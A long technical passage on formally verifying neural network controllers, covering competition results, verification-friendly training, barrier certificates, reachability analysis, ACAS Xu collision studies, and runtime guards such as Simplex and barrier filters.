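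The choice of problems also affects the figures. The transformer set and the 100-class image set leave out every image that a basic linear-bound method could already prove, so a random sample of images would give a higher success rate. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed both sets, along with several others. The results compare the tools fairly on the same problems, but they don't measure the share of industrial problems that the tools could solve.

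Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track grew to 24 sets with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (94 per cent). Its share hardly fell, even though the main track now included seven sets from the previous year's second track, including the transformers and VGG-16.

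Second place went to a newcomer, vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the known techniques, including linear bounds, integer programming and branch-and-bound on a GPU. Building a competitive verification tool used to take a research group years, but is evidently now much quicker.

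SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much the sophisticated methods contribute. It searches for a violation, calculates linear bounds and stops if these are inconclusive, without ever splitting the problem. It found 1,007 violations, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A quick search often finds a violation because one bad input is enough, but a proof has to cover all the inputs, and for most of these problems that took more than a single pass of linear bounds.

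Tools can now also handle more complex requirements. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by joining two copies of a network and comparing their outputs. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small region. They succeeded only with small networks. In 2026, the competition introduced a format for requirements that refer to several networks or several copies of one. The competition's second track had 50 such problems about whether the ACAS Xu networks respond in a consistent direction when an input rises or falls.

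Even VGG-16 is tiny beside the largest AI models, but size alone does not make a proof impossible. One set of competition problems includes networks with up to 67 million stored numbers but only two inputs, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 32 problems in the set, each for all inputs between −2 and 2. For the large networks that classify photographs, however, the requirements cover only small changes to particular images, not every image a camera might capture.

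### Training networks that are easier to prove

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to analyse. For example, x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) are equal for every x, but the second form adds two undecided neurons. One set of competition problems uses this kind of rewriting to make known networks harder to analyse without changing their behaviour. Training can instead favour weights that leave few neurons undecided.

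A common method is interval bound propagation. For each training example, the software calculates interval bounds on the network's outputs for a small range of inputs around it. Besides the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer on the example itself, the network is penalised if the bounds allow a wrong answer anywhere in the range. The weights gradually shift until these quickly computed bounds are good enough, which leaves less work for the verification tool.

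The two-neuron network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the network should output the absolute value of x, and training can multiply its output by a weight w. With w = 1 the network is exactly right, but interval bounds only show that y ≤ 2. For them to prove y ≤ 1.5 without splitting, w has to fall to 0.75, and the network then outputs 0.75 when the right answer is 1. The original network already met the requirement, so this loss of accuracy only makes the proof easier.

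Practical methods limit this loss by mixing the two penalties, but it remains large. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way with recent techniques. An image counts as "proved" if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves that answer robust within 1,000 seconds. The permitted change is the most any pixel value may move, as a share of its full range.

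| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Proved | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

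Networks with ordinary training correctly classify well over 90 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training for robustness to changes of 8/255 lowers this to 57 per cent, and robustness is proved for only 35 per cent of the images. No carmaker could use a pedestrian detector with these results. Networks trained for changes of 2/255 do much better, but robustness is still proved for only about two-thirds of the images at best.

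The wide network in the second row classifies more images correctly than the standard one but has proofs of robustness for fewer of them. It may still be the more robust of the two, because if every image that ran out of time were in fact robust, its total would be 74.6 per cent and the standard network's 72.6 per cent. Training can therefore produce a better network without anyone being able to confirm that it is better. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing without giving an answer.

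Training a network so that its properties can be proved looks more promising for small control networks, which have few inputs and must meet requirements about physical quantities. One competition benchmark covers networks that judge whether a controlled machine is in a safe state. Each network is first trained and then fine-tuned, and the training software can use the verifier's results as a guide. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 networks correct and found violations in the other six. The benchmark includes the versions before and after fine-tuning for each task, so these totals are consistent with fine-tuning having repaired every network, but they are not enough to confirm it.

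### What a "verified" answer establishes

When a tool reports that it has verified a requirement, it has established one statement:

for every input x in the set X, the network's output f(x) lies in the set Y

X and Y are the sets that the engineers wrote down, and f is the network with its weights as they were at the time. The statement has no exceptions and is not probabilistic. Its great advantage over the simulated encounters is that it covers inputs no tester would have thought of. But it depends on the tool being free of errors, and tools sometimes give wrong answers.

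Retraining the network changes f, which invalidates the proof. This is less of a problem than for road tests, where a software change casts doubt on years of driving. The time limits for all 186 ACAS Xu checks add up to six hours, so a team could repeat the whole set overnight after each change. Frequent retraining would be much harder to accommodate with a slow proof, such as the 50-hour one of 2017.

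The statement gives no information about inputs outside X. If X covers gaps from 10 to 60 metres and the radar reports 9, the network's output could be anything. The statement also does not show that Y is the right condition. The 35 networks, for example, violated a requirement that was itself mistaken. If the tool runs out of time, the requirement may be true or false. When the tool does report a violation, the network breaks the requirement on that input, but this is not always dangerous in practice, since X may include combinations of speed, distance and angle that never occur in flight.

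The proof also covers only one decision at a time. The ACAS Xu results show that a network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and coming from the left. They don't show that the turn is sharp enough, or that the next piece of advice won't undo it. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice avoids collisions. Sasaki and colleagues (2026), who report on a separate competition for networks that control machines, make the same distinction, explaining that VNN-COMP deals with the network in isolation, whereas their category deals with the closed loop of network and machine.

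## Proving that the network and the machine it controls stay safe together

A network can meet every requirement on its own outputs and still cause a crash. Suppose a tool has proved that the car-following network brakes fully whenever the gap is under 30 metres and shrinking by more than 5 metres per second. If the gap is shrinking by 20 metres per second and full braking reduces this closing speed by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop the gap from shrinking. Braking that starts at 30 metres is too late, even though the network behaves as proved. To rule out such failures, engineers have to analyse the closed loop of network and car.

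### Following the cars for five seconds

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for closed-loop analysis tools, includes a version of the car-following problem, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and then brakes. The network's car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The required gap is again 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. The model includes a small drag term like the one that overturned Tran and colleagues' proof, but the cars start farther apart than they did in that study.

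A tool that uses simple ranges would proceed as follows.

1. It bounds the network's command for all the starting states at once, using the methods for a single network. Suppose the answer is between −0.5 and 1 metre per second squared (invented figures).
2. It moves the cars forward by 0.1 seconds. The car ahead is still 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second faster, so the gap grows to between 79.18 and 100.22 metres. The engine and brakes respond gradually, and the car's acceleration moves only about 18 per cent of the way to the commanded value.
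3. It checks the requirement for the whole 0.1 seconds, since a violation could occur between two decisions. The smallest possible gap is 79 metres and the largest required gap is about 52.3 metres, so this step passes.
4. It takes the new ranges as the starting point and repeats the process, 50 times in all.

The car ahead slows by about 9 metres per second over the five seconds. The gap therefore grows at first and then shrinks, and the last steps are the hardest to prove.

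### How the errors grow

Each step adds some states that the cars could never enter, and the next step has to treat them as possible. Suppose the calculated upper limit on the car's acceleration is always 0.5 metres per second squared too high. The lower limit on the gap is then 0.25 metres too small after one second and 6.25 metres too small after five seconds. By then, the calculated upper limit on the car's speed is also 2.5 metres per second too high, which adds another 3.5 metres to the required gap. Together, these errors use up almost 10 metres of margin.

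In practice, the error also compounds. A wider range of gaps gives the network a wider range of inputs, which leads to a wider range of commands, which widens the range of gaps further. If each step widened the set by 10 per cent, 50 steps would make it 117 times as wide.

Simple ranges also lose the connections between quantities, as they did in the two-neuron network. Even if the network commands hard braking at 79 metres and none at 100 metres, the tool has to consider a car that is 79 metres away and not braking. Rotation causes a similar loss. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide. If that box is then turned and boxed in the same way, and so on, the square stays the same size but the box is 16 times as wide as the square after eight turns.

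Better tools use shapes that keep more of these connections. Some describe the set with polynomials and a small error term. Most also split the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Both remedies take extra time, and the machine's physics may take up more of it than the network does. In *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*, Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022) compared three tools on 225 closed-loop problems. At least one tool solved 97.3 per cent of them. NNV spent 95 per cent of its time on the physics and 5 per cent on the networks.

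### Safety without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds does not show that the system stays safe after that. In the competition's scenario, even a car that held its speed while the car ahead braked would pass, because the gap would still be at least 67 metres after five seconds. If the car ahead kept braking, the gap would become too small less than two seconds later.

An invariant set can be used to prove that the network and the machine it controls stay safe together. It is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If all the starting states lie in the set and no unsafe state does, the system is safe as long as the model holds. The emergency-braking requirement of Rueß and Burton, EB(S) ⊆ S, defines such a set.

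Engineers can prove that a set is invariant with a barrier certificate, which is a function B that gives every state x a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- dB/dt ≤ 0 along every trajectory, so B never rises as the system moves.

A system that starts at or below 0 and never rises cannot reach an unsafe state, because every unsafe state is above 0. This argument does not require calculating the system's path.

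A car that brakes for a stationary obstacle gives a simple example. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b the rate at which it brakes. The certificate is

B = v² / 2b − d

The first term of B is the distance the car needs to stop. If the car has hit the obstacle, d is negative and B is positive. While the car brakes, v falls at the rate b and d falls at the rate v, so dB/dt = −v + v = 0. With v = 10, b = 5 and d = 12, B starts at 10 − 12 = −2. A second later the car has slowed to 5 metres per second and is 4.5 metres from the obstacle, so B is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2. B stays at −2 until the car stops, 2 metres short of the obstacle.

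If the third condition were applied literally, the network would have to brake at the rate b even a kilometre from the obstacle. Engineers can relax the condition, because the system stays safe if B is falling whenever it equals 0. If b is slightly below the car's full braking rate, the network only has to brake fully once the distance has shrunk to v²/2b. A network that acts every 0.1 seconds has to start braking about a metre earlier when the car is travelling at 10 metres per second.

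A safe set turns the question of whether the machine will always stay safe into a requirement on single decisions, which the fast tools for isolated networks can check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer built their method on this idea, and their condition for the car-following gap has this form. They reuse safety proofs from control theory to get guarantees without a time limit. Someone must first find a suitable safe set, which is easy for a braking car but much harder for a machine with many interacting parts.

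Software can also search for a certificate. Recent work on learned certificates, such as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), still cites the barrier certificate framework of Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate used a second neural network as the function B in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020). One program trains a candidate, and a solver looks for a state that breaks one of the three conditions. Any such state is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none exists.

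This approach had mixed results in the studies that Silva Neto and colleagues reviewed. Peruffo and colleagues succeeded on invented benchmark systems with up to eight dimensions, and a group led by Zhao obtained satisfactory results for a driverless vehicle. In another study by a group led by Zhao, the method did not avoid every potentially unsafe situation in an invented case. If the search finds no certificate, the system may still be safe, because the program may have missed a suitable function.

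### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and its memory cost

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the largest possible safe set. It asks from which states some controller could keep the system safe, even against the worst disturbance. Engineers choose a function g(x) that measures the margin in each state, such as the distance to the obstacle. They then calculate a value V(x), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller always acts as well as possible:

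V(x) = min( g(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(x′) )

Here x′ is the state a moment later. The calculation starts with V = g and applies the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The safe set contains the states where V is at least 0. For the braking car, these are the states where d ≥ v²/2b, so the method finds the boundary that had to be assumed in the previous example. To analyse a particular network, engineers can replace the best command with the network's command.

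The usual method stores V at the points of a grid, and each added dimension multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per value, two dimensions need 80 kilobytes, four need 800 megabytes, and six need about 8 terabytes. The competition's car-following model has six state variables, but replacing the two positions with the gap between them leaves five, which need 80 gigabytes. A quadrotor model with 12 variables would need 8 trillion terabytes.

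A coarser grid uses less memory but is less precise. With 20 points per dimension, six dimensions fit into about 500 megabytes, but a gap that ranges over 100 metres then has a grid point only about every 5 metres. The values between points are estimates, so the result is sound only if somebody also bounds the error. The method therefore works best for simplified models with few variables. Silva Neto and colleagues describe how Gillula and Tomlin used it to restrict a learning quadcopter's actions while it followed a ground vehicle. In a trial without obstacles, the real quadcopter never lost the vehicle. Such safe sets are also useful for checking a network's commands while the system runs.

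### Results from the 2026 competition

Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP in 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues ran them on the same hardware. The competition had 12 benchmarks, some with several cases. The table shows the most informative results. A dash means the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
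| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | unknown | proved, 67 s | – | proved, 14 min |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated | proved, 4 s |

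The quadrotor has to climb to a given height and stay there. CROWN-Reach proved this only after splitting the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. That is a trillionth of the original set's volume, so the proof is of little practical use.

The docking problem has only four variables and a small network. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verification to the limit's curved shape. The margin can also be as small as 7 millimetres per second, because the fastest permitted start, 0.396 metres per second, can occur where the limit is 0.403. An over-approximation of that size makes the result inconclusive. JuliaReach proved the requirement when the range of starting speeds was halved. Simulated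 runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew out of control over the 40 seconds.

In the navigation task, training a second network on whole sets of states instead of single points cut CORA's verification time from almost seven minutes to about two seconds.

The competition also includes a problem in which an aircraft descends towards another one flying 39 to 41 metres below it. At each of the next ten seconds, it must be more than 30 metres above or below the other aircraft. The eight cases combine four descent rates with two assumptions about how strongly the pilot follows the network's advice. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved three cases safe and five unsafe, each in under half a second. JuliaReach gave the same results on the four cases it was used for.

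These violations are real, but not all of them show a fault in the network. In the fastest descent, at 8.7 metres per second, even the strongest pull-up in the model (a third of gravity) takes 11.5 metres to stop the aircraft sinking. The aircraft has only about 10, so no advice could have met the requirement. The two aircraft are also at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near-collision.

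immrax analysed a modified control loop. In the benchmarks the network acts at fixed intervals and the machine holds each command until the next one, but immrax assumes that the network responds continuously. Its time for car-following, the fastest of the four, is therefore for a slightly different system. The modification reversed the result for the single pendulum, where the network meets the requirement if it acts every 0.05 seconds and breaks it if it acts continuously. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), the same modification had already led to different results on two benchmarks. Neither answer is wrong, but only the one whose loop matches the real machine can support its safety argument.

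The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than some networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. Tools fail on some problems because there are too many steps. In one benchmark, the network controls a cart that balances a pole, making a decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 in all. CORA verified this benchmark only after reducing each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states.

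### Closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft how to turn, are a harder test because the system switches between networks as it runs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) argued that a safety proof must include the aircraft's motion, and proved two hypothetical avoidance systems safe. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) then analysed the ACAS Xu networks. They objected that the earlier method checked safety only at separate instants. Their own method also covers the time between them.

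Clavière and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly at the same height, at 213 and 183 metres per second, and that the other aircraft appears 2.4 kilometres away and flies straight. They counted coming within about 150 metres as a collision. They divided the possible positions and headings of the other aircraft into 198,764 cells and followed each for up to 20 seconds. At every second, an over-approximated set of states might allow any of the five pieces of advice, so following every sequence could produce 5^20, or almost 10^14, branches. To avoid this, they merged similar sets so that there were never more than five. They split any cell they could not prove safe into eight parts, and repeated this once if necessary.

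After 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. Silva Neto and colleagues report a higher figure of 98.8 per cent from the same group's work, leaving 1.2 per cent unproved. A better way of bounding the networks may explain the improvement. A French summary of the later version, *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2021), mentions a second bounding tool that the 2020 paper did not use.

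Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which the networks' advice leads to a collision. They allowed the full range of speeds and worked backwards from the crash. For each of 1.27 million groups of collision states, they calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on these earlier states and discarded those where the networks would not have given the advice that leads to the crash. If the search reached a distance of 18.5 kilometres, where the system switches on, it had found a complete path from a normal encounter to a collision.

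To make the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, so the analysis can run it instead of bounding its outputs. The search usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying the paths without rounding also led to collisions. This happened even though the analysis made favorable assumptions, with perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flew straight.

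In one especially worrying case, a faster aircraft approaches from behind and the system's own aircraft is already moving out of its way, but the system then orders a turn back into the faster aircraft's path. In another case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the other aircraft passes directly behind, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The network therefore receives a completely different number even though the position has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

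The collisions do not contradict the proofs by Clavière and colleagues, who fixed both aircraft's speeds. Many of the collisions involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the controlled aircraft to speeds of 305 to 366 metres per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. They found another collision just below this range, at 294 metres per second. The proof applies only to a system that actually rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each at 366 metres per second, would close by over 700 metres between checks, more than twice the width of the collision zone.

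Random simulation would also have revealed that the system was unsafe. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When their heights were converging, the same number produced an average of 0.07, or about one collision in every 21 million encounters. The simulations also missed the extreme cases. In 150 million encounters with converging heights, they found no collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 105 metres per second.

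### When the answer is "unknown"

An "unknown" result leaves the third premise of the safety argument unsupported for the states concerned, but it is not evidence that the system is dangerous. The result depends on the tool and its settings as well as on the system. For example, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the quadrotor, but CORA found a proof for the same problem.

Some unknown results are unavoidable. Clavière and colleagues explain that when such a system's motion follows nonlinear equations, the exact question of whether it can reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case. Bak and Tran avoid this difficulty by changing the system to include rounding. If they keep refining the rounding, they either prove the rounded version safe or find a collision in the original, though the computing time may become impractical.

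The 90.3 per cent of states that Clavière and colleagues proved safe is not a probability of safety, because it counts all starting positions and headings equally, and real traffic does not produce them equally often. They proved only about 75 per cent of the states in which the other aircraft approached from ahead on the left or right. If most real encounters were of that kind, the proof would cover far less than 90.3 per cent of them. Even with 98.8 per cent of states proved, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a year (an invented figure) spread evenly across the states would have about 120 without a proof.

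Engineers can split the unproved states further, try another tool or train a different network. Silva Neto and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which the analysis proved 10 of 12 network designs safe for the same simple machine, and engineers need only one such design. Engineers can also exclude the unproved states from the operating domain, if the system can reliably avoid them, or switch to a more trusted controller in those states. If they rely on simulation instead, the safety claim for those states is only as strong as the tests.

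The safety case should record the difference. For the car, claim 2.2 ("the modelled car keeps that gap") would have to specify the starting gaps, speeds and length of time that the proof covers. Any other state in the operating domain would need its own claim and evidence, or would remain an open defeater.

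## Guarding an unproven network with a proven fallback

Closed-loop analysis leaves some states without a proof, and it cannot handle large networks. Engineers can still support a safety claim in these cases if they let the network act only while a simpler, trusted controller could take over in time. They then have to prove that the trusted controller and the handover work, but they need no proof about the network.

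### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is called Simplex. Lui Sha and others developed it for complicated control software, and *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to neural networks. Besides the network, it has a guard that checks each command before it takes effect, a fallback controller simple enough to analyse (such as a rule that brakes fully), and a switch that selects which controller's command to pass on.

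No fallback controller can rescue a machine from every state. If a car needs 40 metres to stop, full braking can keep it from hitting a wall 50 metres away, but not one 30 metres away. Phan and colleagues call a state recoverable if the fallback controller can take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. The guard accepts a command only if it will leave the machine in a recoverable state at the next check.

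The proof begins with the machine in a recoverable state. If the guard accepts the network's command, the next state is also recoverable, because that is what the guard tested. If the guard rejects the command, the fallback controller takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state and keeps it in recoverable states. The machine is therefore in a recoverable state at every check, and every recoverable state is safe.

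This argument does not depend on how the network chooses its commands, so it would hold for a network of any size, even one with random output. Unlike a proof about the network itself, it also remains valid after retraining. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applies the same approach to a self-driving race car. The software that plans the car's path changes often and has no safety rating, and a supervisor built to the strictest automotive safety level checks every path.

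This design shifts the safety work to the guard and the fallback controller. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, list three claims that engineers must support. The guard has to detect trouble early enough, the fallback controller has to keep the system safe after taking over, and neither the network nor the guard may cause the fallback controller to fail. The last claim is easy to overlook, but a network stuck in an endless loop could freeze the computer that also runs the fallback controller, so engineers may need separate hardware and a time limit for each command. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which describes working versions for a balancing pendulum and a small rover, concludes that the design adds considerable complexity to hardware and software.

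### When the guard has to act

The switching rule for a car approaching a stationary obstacle follows from the braking distance. Suppose that the guard checks every Δ seconds, the network can accelerate the car by at most a, and the fallback controller can rely on braking at the rate b. If the guard accepts the network's command, the car may accelerate until the next check. In that time it covers vΔ + aΔ²/2 and reaches the speed v + aΔ, and it must still have room to stop. The guard therefore has to act now if the distance d to the obstacle is less than

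vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)² / 2b

At 20 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds, a worst-case acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a braking deceleration of 5, the three terms are 2, 0.01 and 40.8 metres, so the guard has to act at about 43 metres.

If engineers can rely on braking of only 3 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road may be wet, the last term grows to 68 metres and the guard has to act at about 70. The delay between checks adds less than 3 metres in the first case, but the cautious braking figure adds 27. On a dry road, the car would then brake long before it needed to. On a bend where the driver can see only 43 metres ahead, a guard designed for braking of 5 metres per second squared would allow a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and one designed for 3 would allow only about 15.5 (56 km/h).

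The opposite error, assuming too much braking, is worse. If the guard assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the road allows only 3 m/s², it acts 43 metres from the obstacle and the car hits it at almost 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h.

Engineers can reduce this loss by measuring conditions while the system runs. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, did so with a quadcopter that learned to control its altitude in flight. Their earlier method, from *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, was used on the quadcopter that followed a ground vehicle and assumed a fixed worst-case disturbance. The later method estimated the worst disturbance from flight data. The learned controller outperformed the researchers' hand-tuned one, and the quadcopter stayed safe. However, conditions can change after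 they are measured. A car that had measured good grip for an hour could still meet a patch of ice. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, point out that such learned limits may fail to preserve safety if they are inaccurate.

A second rule determines when the network gets control back. In the original Simplex design, the network stayed off until a person re-enabled it. If the guard returned control as soon as the state allowed, the network might accelerate, trigger the guard at the next check and make the car jerk back and forth. Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The network regains control of their simulated rover only when the rover is far enough from every obstacle that the guard will not need to act for the next few steps.

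### Shields and barrier filters

Simplex replaces the network's command completely. Several related designs try to interfere less.

Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers write the safety requirement in formal logic and build a model with a finite number of states and actions. Software then works out which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The shield either restricts the network to the remaining actions or replaces an unsafe action after the network chooses it. This method suits a robot moving between rooms better than a car, whose speed and position vary continuously. For a machine like a car, engineers first have to divide the states into a finite number of cells, which causes the same memory problem as Hamilton–Jacobi grids.

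A shield can also protect the machine during training, when the network makes most of its mistakes, but the network may learn little from it. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a network had to keep upright. In one version, safe commands replaced the network's unrecoverable ones, and the network trained on the replacements. In the other, the network trained on its own unrecoverable commands, with a large penalty for each. The researchers then tested the networks without the shield from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties gave none in 500 steps. The test covered only one simple machine, and the penalty method was the researchers' own, but the result suggests that a network trained behind a shield may come to depend on it.

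Barrier filters handle continuous commands by changing them as little as possible. They use a safety margin, which for the braking car is the earlier barrier certificate with its sign reversed:

h = d − v² / 2b

The filter does not let this margin shrink by more than a fixed fraction α of its current value per second. For the car, this limits the acceleration to at most

b(αh/v − 1)

With v = 20, b = 5 and α = 0.5 (an invented setting), a car 120 metres from the obstacle can accelerate as the network commands. At 80 metres it may no longer accelerate, at 60 it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, and at 40 it must brake fully. The ride is smoother than with Simplex, but the filter starts to limit a commanded acceleration of 2 metres per second squared at 96 metres, more than twice the distance at which the Simplex guard acts. With a larger α, the filter would intervene later and then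 brake more sharply.

A filter of this family has flown on a fighter aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with 14 test points over five flights. Their filter simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current state and finds the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

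command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The constant β sets how late the change comes.

A human pilot gave the commands instead of a network, and was told to try to exceed the limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits but exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because its control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than in the model. Near the altitude floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less authority near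 the limit, but chose not to.

In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The filter's model had no equation for airspeed, and the filter set no limits on it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow. A guard enforces only the requirements engineers give it, so it doesn't protect against hazards they leave out.

### Fail-safe trajectories recomputed while driving

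A fixed rule such as "brake fully" is too crude for city traffic, where swerving onto the hard shoulder may be the best escape. The guard can instead compute a new escape plan several times a second. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, presents a method for doing this.

1. The car's usual planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path.
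2. The guard calculates every place that each nearby vehicle and pedestrian could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid all of those places.
4. From that moment, it plans an escape that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a permitted place.
5. If it finds an escape, the car may follow the proposed path up to that moment. If not, the car follows the escape plan from the previous round, which is still valid.

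The fifth step makes the method safe even when a calculation fails, because the car never starts a manoeuvre without a verified way out of it.

Pek and Althoff tried the method in 127 experiments with a BMW. In one, they replaced the planner with software that commanded random speeds and side-to-side swerves. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle, then carried out its escape plan and stopped in front of the dummy. Checks in the three scenarios they describe took 13 to 26 milliseconds. These tests show that the car can carry out its escape plans, but not that its sensors would detect the danger in time, because the other vehicle in the cut-in test existed only in the car's computer and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements.

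Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. In critical scenarios from recorded traffic, the car carried out only safe manoeuvres even when its planner ignored other road users. The guarantee has to assume legal behaviour, because a guard that allowed for every possible swerve by an oncoming car would rarely let its own car move. But people do break traffic rules, and the guarantee does not cover the resulting crashes. It also depends on the car detecting every road user in view, which is usually done by a neural network.

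### Fallbacks that nobody has proved

For some machines, a provably safe fallback controller is as hard to build as a provably safe network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by having the guard check complete plans. The fallback controller takes the network's next command and adds its own commands, which should bring the machine to a permanently safe state. The guard simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the guard stores it and the machine carries out the first command. Otherwise, the machine continues with the last plan that passed. Neither controller needs a safety proof, because the machine follows only plans that have passed the guard's check.

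They tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of ACAS Xu networks, whose advice derives from a table that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft. With three, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 53 metres of each other, while the guard kept them at least 488 metres apart, above the required 457 metres (1,500 feet). With 15 aircraft, the closest approach exceeded the requirement by 15 centimetres, and the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

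Such a narrow margin is possible because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the guard predicted. Wind would immediately push a real aircraft more than 15 centimetres off its predicted path, so a real system would need to check a range of possible futures. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds for seven simulated robots with simple linear motion. The F-16s are harder because they take longer to simulate. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, but simulating 15 in turn would be less than four times faster. In the two seconds between decisions, the guard could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. It would need faster code or many processors to simulate the whole crossing in time.

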